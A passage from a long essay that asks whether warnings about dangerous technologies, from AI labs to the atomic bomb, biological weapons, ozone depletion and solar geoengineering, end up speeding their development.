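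The same method helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, so it also helped start the commercial boom. Research on making AI do what people want tends to have this effect because customers want the same thing. Such work both benefits safety and speeds up AI development.

Careful companies may also set an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within eight months. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic influenced them, although governments were also pressing all three companies at the time. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, which Khlaaf and Myers West criticize.

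The companies have a poorer record of keeping promises about how they would govern themselves. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race. Three years later it rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumor about a company founded by its former employees. At DeepMind, Suleyman pushed hardest for Google to accept an ethics and safety board, but the LessWrong reviewer judges that he lacked the political skill to be effective.

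Altman also hoped that a strong leader would discourage others. The programmer Simon Willison published part of an email from the trial, dated October 1, 2022, in which Altman told OpenAI's board he thought one of its policies would discourage rivals from releasing equally powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". ChatGPT, released two months later, had the opposite effect. Investors rushed to fund competitors, and Amazon alone put $4 billion into Anthropic.

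Defenders of the founders can argue that without them, Facebook might have led the field and might well have been less careful. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016. But Hassabis had turned down Facebook's higher offer because Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and someone who thinks that has less reason to hurry. The founders who feared AI most usually also expected the most from it, which made them both more careful and faster.

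### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the companies warn about AI to impress investors, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Sam Altman once said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning".

AI researchers used to expect warnings about AI to slow its development. *EP 7: The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the years just before OpenAI, describes how researchers felt threatened by outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom and worried that talk of danger would hurt funding. They may have been wrong, but they had experience raising money. Facebook also invested heavily in AI while its chief executive dismissed the danger.

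The charge can mean that the founders don't believe their own warnings, or that the warnings attract money whether or not they are sincere. The first is hard to believe of OpenAI's founders, because their emails to one another discussed AGI dictatorship when they had no investors to impress. A founder can also believe a warning and benefit commercially from it, as Altman perhaps does.

OpenAI's emails show more clearly that its ideals helped it recruit people. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". The opening they drafted promised to benefit humanity as a whole and did not mention extinction. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing all of OpenAI's research might make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied that becoming less open would make sense as AGI got closer, but that sharing everything was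 the right strategy for the moment "for recruitment purposes". Two years later Brockman wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground".

An AI company's moral appeal depends partly on fear, because researchers will accept less pay to join a company they see as good only if they think another is dangerous. The warnings about AI may therefore have persuaded employees more than investors. Idealism also probably mattered most in the early years, when a small nonprofit couldn't match Google's salaries.

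To show that warnings attracted investors, a critic would need evidence from investors, such as a memo in which they cite the risk of extinction as a sign of a company's value. Comparing companies would also help. Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, raised about $2 billion in 2025 for a start-up that said far less about catastrophe than Safe Superintelligence did. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors were paying mainly for famous researchers.

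OpenAI's emails about investors support the same conclusion. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that four or five large companies might invest even though OpenAI would cap their returns. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons", meaning that they wanted to use the technology. However, lawyers chose which of these emails to put before the court, and they were arguing about a charity's promises, so they had little reason to look for evidence that fear of AI had helped to sell it.

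## How a warning about a German bomb led to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, whose name Altman borrowed in 2015, also began with people who wanted to stop somebody worse from getting there first. They were physicists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, who feared a German atomic bomb. Historians know a great deal about what the physicists asked for and how governments responded, so this is probably the best case for testing whether a warning can speed up the development of a dangerous technology.

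### A letter to the president

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, and each of those hit another atom, the reaction would keep growing and release enormous energy. Szilard did not yet know which element would do this, but he saw that the reaction might be used to make a bomb. In 1936 he gave his patent to the British navy to keep it secret.

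In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and several physicists soon realized that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi to hold back some results, but a French team published its measurements in the spring of 1939. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports that the German war office started a secret nuclear project immediately after a meeting on April 29, 1939.

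That summer Szilard sought out Albert Einstein, whose name would get a president's attention. In a letter dated August 2, Einstein told Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that one carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) identifies as the most worrying detail. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep officials in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and help university laboratories find money, partly from private donors, but he did not ask for a bomb.

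According to the Library of Congress (2020), Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, waited until October 11 to deliver the letter because he wanted to read it to the president himself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Roosevelt concluded Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". By saying "us", Roosevelt described the United States as the thing under threat, although the country was not yet at war.

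Roosevelt accepted the warning but took no extraordinary measures. He set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist, which began with $6,000 for experiments. Ord calculates that the government spent only about $15 million on the bomb over the next three years. Szilard believed that short-sighted officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

### What made the government hurry

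The push came from Britain, where two more refugees feared a German bomb. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. The estimate was far too low, but it made a bomb look like something a country could finish during the war. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with another one. For that reason, they argued, Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with its own bomb.

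A British committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed its report away without showing it to his scientists. Even Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, doubted the "wild notions" of atomic bombs, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science*. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States that August to find out why nobody had replied, and he won over several influential scientists. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had wanted to shelve the work until after the war, but he now told the physicists that if such a weapon was coming, "we must do it first", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014).

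On October 9, 1941, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who approved more research but told him not to start production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and on January 19 Roosevelt returned Bush's latest report with a handwritten "OK". The project was now short of time rather than money, and the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* attributes the new urgency to the war and to the fear that Germany was ahead.

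General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942, and over the next three years the government spent more than 100 times as much on it as in the previous three. The project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. American scientists had guessed in 1941 that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but by Ord's figures it cost about $1.1 billion. In June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Yet its total cost equaled only nine days of American war spending, so the government, already fighting for survival, could pay for it and hide it from nearly all of Congress.

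Some of the scientists did, at one point, put humanity first. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the research, later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The team redid its calculations and concluded that the fire could not spread. Compton seems to have been ready to lose the race over this danger, which would have killed the winners too and which physicists could check by calculation. Ord complains that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and notes that in 1954 American scientists misjudged a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with three times the expected force.

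### The German bomb that did not exist

By the end of 1942 Germany had decided a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and its research never grew into an industrial project. American leaders didn't know this. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that they had little reliable intelligence about the German program until late in the war. Ord thinks their fear was reasonable, since Germany had started early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

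German physicists, especially Werner Heisenberg, also worried that the other side would get a bomb first, according to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Ord judges that signs of the American work sped up the German program slightly, so the attempt to beat Germany probably made a German bomb a little more likely. He still defends the attempt, because the worst outcome would have been for Hitler to be the only one with the weapon.

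Groves sent investigators into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, in captured Strasbourg, their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army quotes Goudsmit as later noting that this was eight months before the first American test.

Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because the German threat had gone. The others had reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, and Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project spent about half of its money during 1944, on plants that were only beginning to produce. James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt in March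 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that the government would have rejected such an expensive project at the start if it had offered no help against Germany, because American strategy put Europe first. By 1945 the government had already paid for most of the project, so that objection no longer mattered.

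*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes how the bomb project's purpose gradually changed from deterring Germany to making a first strike on Japan. He thinks this explains why scientists such as Szilard, who had joined to protect people from Hitler, seem to have had a change of heart.

The nation was still the thing to be protected, but the enemy had changed. Officials didn't need a new warning, because the factories, the budget and the secrecy were already in place. In 1939 Szilard had needed Einstein and Sachs to reach Roosevelt, but the government was short of people who understood uranium. By 1945 it employed thousands of them, and Groves could ignore any who objected.

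### Warnings on behalf of humanity

Some of the same physicists now warned that the bomb endangered everyone. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and invite it to share control. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets, and in September the two leaders rejected the idea and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking secrets. Ord thinks the plan risked little because Soviet spies were already sending Moscow the best American research.

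Szilard tried to repeat his success of 1939, and in March 1945 Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction. Roosevelt died before seeing it, and President Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, and that Congress would expect results for the $2 billion spent on it.

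In June 1945 Szilard joined a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel Prize winner who had fled Germany. The Franck Report predicted that the American monopoly would last only a few years. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before witnesses from many countries. They also appealed to the national interest, noting that Americans were easy targets because they were crowded into a few large industrial areas. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. The Soviet Union immediately expanded its program, now that it knew a bomb would work.

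After the war, many people came to believe that the bomb had tied everyone's fate together. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) calls such ideas "nuclear one-worldisms" and notes that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. For a few months, the idea influenced American policy. In March 1946, Undersecretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, released a report that Oppenheimer had done much to write. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could catch a country hiding a bomb program inside a civilian one, so it proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country seized a plant or opened its own mine, the others would have a clear warning.

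Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with these words. But Baruch had changed the plan so that no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first, at a time when only the United States had any.

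Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until other countries could no longer arm themselves, and two weeks after Baruch's speech the United States tested a bomb in the Pacific. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on December 25, 1946. Days later the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. Oppenheimer, the scientist who had done the most to design it, had little say in how his government promoted it because he had declined to work for Baruch.

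Baruch's language was extremely alarming, yet both governments still put their own country first. Stalin was already building a bomb and appears never to have seriously considered international control, so better wording probably would not have changed the result. The failure fits Sears's theory, but it is weak evidence that framing alone determined the outcome.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American experts had expected it in 1953 at the earliest, according to the historian Houghton. They had greatly overestimated the German program, which never produced a bomb, and then underestimated the Soviet one.

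Teller and others wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. In October the committee unanimously opposed a crash program. Six of its members wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and would threaten "the future of the human race". One of the six was Conant, who wanted no country to build it, although in 1941 he had wanted the United States to be first to build the atomic bomb.

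The committee's members were official government advisers, so they had a better chance of being heard than Szilard or Franck. On January 31, 1950, Truman met his senior officials for about seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build it, and when the officials said yes, he decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one the next year. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

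Outside government, the hydrogen bomb strengthened the case for protecting humanity as a whole. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) studies the "nuclear realists", intellectuals who thought the weapon had made politics among separate states dangerously outdated. But these writers had even less access to Truman than Oppenheimer did.

### A race against missiles that weren't there

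In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Some American estimates soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

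President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from spy planes, but he didn't want to reveal how much those planes had seen. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. By September, American analysts using satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 missile launchers, though the true number was probably four.

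Kennedy sped up production anyway, partly from fear of falling behind and partly because officials wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The episode is still harder to excuse than the race with Germany. In 1942 nobody in Washington knew what the Germans were doing, but in 1960 the government had good evidence that there was no missile gap. It kept that evidence secret, so voters heard mainly from people who said the gap was real.

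### How the bomb became hard to give up

Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, bases his argument about timing on the early history of the bomb. He sets it out in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which appeared online in the *European Journal of International Relations* on January 12.

In 1946 the United States could have given up the bomb easily, because it had only a few and no alliance yet depended on them. But Rendall describes even Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity. Armies, alliances and strategies later came to depend on the weapons, which is the "lock-in" in Rendall's title. He calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can change a technology easily only while they don't yet know what it will do.

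Most people think nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, and Rendall accepts that they can make a state safer in the short term. But they also create a small chance each year of a much worse war. If that chance were 1 percent a year, an invented figure, the risk would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term, 63 percent over a century and 95 percent over three centuries. The president's own generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to people in other countries and to those not yet born. The next president faces the same incentives. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) compares the threat to asteroids and hundred-year floods, which governments also neglect.

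The argument depends on the yearly risk staying fairly steady. If governments could halve it every 20 years, the total chance of war would be only about 25 percent, even if they kept the weapons forever. Rendall would presumably answer that a government has little reason to work that hard on a danger that will probably outlast it. The absence of nuclear war since 1950 doesn't settle the matter, because a risk of 1 percent a year gives nearly an even chance of getting through 75 years without one.

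Rendall cautiously extends this to AI. Many people think of superintelligence as a one-time danger that will mostly be over if researchers learn to control it. If so, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. But Rendall notes that control may be long and messy work, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and that a solution might not last. Each new system could then seem fairly safe and very profitable while the total risk grows. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

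### Would the bomb have come without the letter?

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that it was vital, since it led to the Uranium Committee and eventually to the Manhattan Project. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* considers the argument that without the letter nobody would have had a bomb by mid-1945.

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks very little would have changed without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but wouldn't come soon. If that view had held, the United States would probably not have had one by 1945, and Wellerstein credits the British report with changing it. He adds that the government itself promoted the story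 of the letter after the war by inserting copies in its first public account of the project, since people would find it hard to object to a bomb that a famous pacifist had thought necessary.

Wellerstein seems to be right about the letter, which probably brought the bomb forward by a few months at most. But warnings could still have made a difference, because the British effort began with one from Frisch and Peierls, who also feared a German bomb. Conant changed his mind for the same reason. Without that fear, it's difficult to see who would have persuaded Roosevelt to spend so much so soon on something so uncertain. The first bomb might then have come several years later, and the Soviet one later still, because Soviet scientists relied on stolen American research and on Hiroshima as proof that a bomb would work.

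The bomb would probably have come eventually. All five major powers in the war tried to develop one, and Frisch later defended working on it by saying that "the idea was reasonably obvious". But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock* quotes Einstein as saying that he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Fear of a German bomb dated from 1939, but major funding came only after scientists thought they knew roughly how to make a bomb and the United States was at war. Einstein's signature on the 1939 warning letter to Roosevelt had achieved little in two years, which suggests that a famous name is not enough to make a government act quickly.

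### Where the comparison with AI fails

Leicht contrasts state-funded nuclear weapons with commercial AI. If Roosevelt had stopped fearing a German bomb in 1942, he could have ended the American project by cutting its funding. AI has become the core business of many of the world's largest companies, which together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Persuading officials that no rival is ahead would therefore do less to stop AI development.

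Ordinary people had no use for enriched uranium in 1946, and even after nuclear power stations arrived, governments could monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who used the electricity. Companies and households use AI directly, and the chips it runs on also do a lot of other work. The agency that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted would have taken over a handful of mines and factories. An equivalent for AI would have to deal with far more owners and customers, though it could start with the few companies that make the most advanced chips.

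**War and secrecy.** Ord warns against treating the bomb as a guide to later technologies, because its builders were fighting a total war and knew they were making a weapon. They also kept the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work, secret until they used one. AI companies sell their systems to the public, so rivals learn what is possible fairly quickly and without spies. There may never be a single event, like the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, that prompts every government to hurry at once.

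An atomic bomb doesn't do anything until someone sets it off. A leader who dreaded the hydrogen bomb could still feel safer owning one, as Truman evidently did. An uncontrollable superintelligence would give leaders no such reason to feel safer, so restraint may be easier for AI than it looks from the nuclear record. The closest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI is the fear that a test would burn the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could settle that question by calculation before anyone built a bomb, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

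## Biological weapons, the ozone layer and climate change

Some warnings on behalf of humanity have worked better than the warnings about the atomic bomb. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Futerman counts four of Sears's ten cases as at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The other six are international control of atomic energy, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity.

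Governments accepted real limits on biological weapons and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though one government secretly broke the limits on biological weapons. Less expectedly, some people now use warnings about climate change to argue for another risky technology, which security officials have started to see as a weapon.

### Giving up germ weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing weapons that spread disease, and according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the program had only just come to fruition. President Richard Nixon ended it on November 25. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics that could harm future generations. He named no enemy and said mankind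 already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. The United States would keep only defensive research, such as work on immunization.

Few leaders with the power to act on humanity framing have used it so plainly. But Nixon also had narrower reasons for giving up biological weapons, which the United States hardly expected to use. Wind and weather made germs unreliable on a battlefield, and he reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Some of his government's scientific advisers also argued that germs could become a poor country's atomic bomb, so a nuclear power had much to gain if nobody had them.

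Nixon also endorsed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then. Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but the British draft covered only biological weapons. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed this separation at first and changed its position in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention the next year, after the United States had destroyed its stocks. The State Department's official history describes Nixon's announcement as a way to prepare for this convention and for Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate did not approve either treaty until the end of 1974.

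The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on defenses against them. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet program behind the treaty

The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its own program at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the program from the 1920s into the 1990s, when it was under the Russian government. In 1973 the Soviet authorities set up an agency called Biopreparat, which ran about 40 research and production sites. FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that the Soviet program employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. The staff split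 their time about equally between new weapons and cures, and some of the weapons were meant for long-range missiles. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, describes it as the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world.

It is hard to say why Soviet leaders did this, because most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Some Soviet biologists seem to have promoted the program partly to get money for genetics, which Stalin's government had suppressed. Officials also told their scientists that the Americans must be cheating, and some historians suspect that American double agents had encouraged this belief by passing Moscow false reports. If so, the Soviet program was partly a response to a threat that did not exist, as the American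 atomic bomb project had been.

Outsiders had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials did not believe this, but some independent scientists found it plausible, and the argument lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The leak did not settle the question because a vaccine factory looks much like a germ weapons factory.

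In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when one of its main signatories built the largest biological weapons program ever. He suggests international control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of cooperation between great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those missiles by treaty in 1972, though the United States withdrew 30 years later.

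Belfield is right that the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the country that most needed restraining. It still had some value. The United States closed a working program and did not reopen it, and no government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons. Nixon's warning doesn't seem to have caused the Soviet expansion, since the Soviet Union already had a program and might have enlarged it anyway. But the convention made the expansion more useful to the Soviets, because their main rival had stopped competing.

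### Defense that spread dangerous skills

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. Coming weeks after the September 11 attacks, they led people to see biological weapons as a terrorist threat to Americans rather than a danger to humanity.

The federal government responded by increasing its spending on civilian biodefense, meaning protection against biological attack, from around half a billion dollars in 2001 to around $4 billion in 2002. Spending came to roughly $60 billion over the decade. The National Institutes of Health's annual spending on biodefense research rose from about $50 million to about $1.6 billion by 2004. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous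 microbes and toxins rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories the country had in total.

Critics such as Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that this made an attack more likely, because it gave many more people access to the microbes and the skills to handle them. If each person with access had one chance in 100,000 of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1 percent a year with 1,000 people and nearly 10 percent with 10,000. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, but more than 10,000 Americans did have clearance to work with such agents by the end of the decade.

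The letters are the critics' best evidence. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the army's biodefense laboratory, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a researcher in a defensive program carried out the attack that led the government to expand such programs.

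Research can also spread knowledge outside the laboratory. In 2011 two teams with American funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. A government advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and both teams published in 2012.

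Defenders of the spending can point to useful products such as the vaccine that American doctors used against mpox in 2022, which existed largely because the government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack. Nobody has shown that a scientist trained with the new money later carried out an attack. Critics have shown that the government increased one kind of risk while reducing another, but not that total risk rose.

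Warnings about biological weapons also reached people who wanted to use them. In 2001 the reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It held a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, said they had noticed these weapons only because their enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan, which achieved little before American forces arrived. This is unusually direct evidence that warnings can start a weapons program, because al-Zawahiri himself gave them as the reason.

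### Why ozone was easier

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring.

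In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to a complete ban. Every country has since joined, and the world has stopped making almost all the chemicals that the protocol first covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

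Without the scientists' warning, nobody would have looked for the damage, but other circumstances made the warning easy to act on. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. DuPont feared that the American government would regulate it at home while its European competitors went on selling, so in 1986 it came out in favor of international limits. Chemists also already had promising substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell.

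The cost was small relative to the benefits, even for a country that acted alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at more than $3 trillion if other countries joined and about $1.4 trillion if none did. The estimated benefits were so large because they covered more than a century, but even much smaller benefits would have exceeded the cost. Because the United States expected to gain whatever other countries did, it had little reason to fear that they would cheat.

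Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after this became public. The treaty also barred its members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

The Montreal Protocol did speed up the adoption of one harmful technology, hydrofluorocarbons. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with these chemicals, which don't deplete ozone but can warm the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too. Even a successful warning can lead people to adopt something with its own dangers, though hydrofluorocarbons were far less harmful than CFCs.

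### From climate emergency to solar geoengineering

*Second Only to Nuclear War*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, traces how scientists who warned about climate change took up language from the controversies over ozone and nuclear winter and combined it with Cold War ideas about human extinction. This culminated in a 1988 conference in Toronto, where participants compared the possible consequences of warming to those of a nuclear war. They proposed that countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third.

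Almost everyone used coal, oil and gas, and countries had few cheap substitutes for them. As emissions rose, some scientists began looking for another way to cool the planet. Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, means reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would probably work quickly and cost far less than replacing fossil fuels. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic, and it might disrupt rainfall and harvests.

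The idea of controlling the climate began as a military one. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, recount that both superpowers spent heavily on weather and climate control during the Cold War. Growing knowledge of greenhouse gases and anger at American weather modification in Vietnam turned many scientists against the work. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against hostile changes to the environment. The United States insisted on weaker wording, so the treaty probably doesn't prevent solar geoengineering. The treaty still helped create a taboo against serious research on it.

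A warning about the climate weakened that taboo. Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, called in 2006 for new research on cooling the climate because governments had done so little about emissions. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on such research over five years. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to it, and Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, raised $60 million from investors.

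Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, explains why the language of emergency suits this technology. Cutting emissions means changing how billions of people live, which gives a defense ministry little to do. Spraying particles into the stratosphere is a specific action that a few governments could take, so it makes climate change look like a problem that security agencies can solve. Those agencies are also used to acting before they are certain of a threat. Young argues that governments might therefore deploy the technology in a hurry, whether or not the climate had reached any threshold scientists had set. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation*, argue that people who see climate change as a threat to their way of life turn from rapid emissions cuts toward promised technologies that would preserve it.

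Groups that promote solar geoengineering already use the language of security, though they disagree about what it would protect. In *SRM as a Tool for Climate Security*, Kabbej (2026) examined public statements by nonprofits, companies and researchers and found that they appealed to the security of the biosphere, vulnerable people, the nation and the international order. One American start-up offers a "heat wave defense system" and suggests using it at military bases. The nonprofit SilverLining speaks of protecting both the whole Earth system and national security. With the Rainey Center, a policy group, it published a report that presents Chinese solar geoengineering as a danger to the United States and calls for "weather sovereignty". Kabbej points out that the report does not mention climate change or rising temperatures, which leaves China as the only threat it describes.

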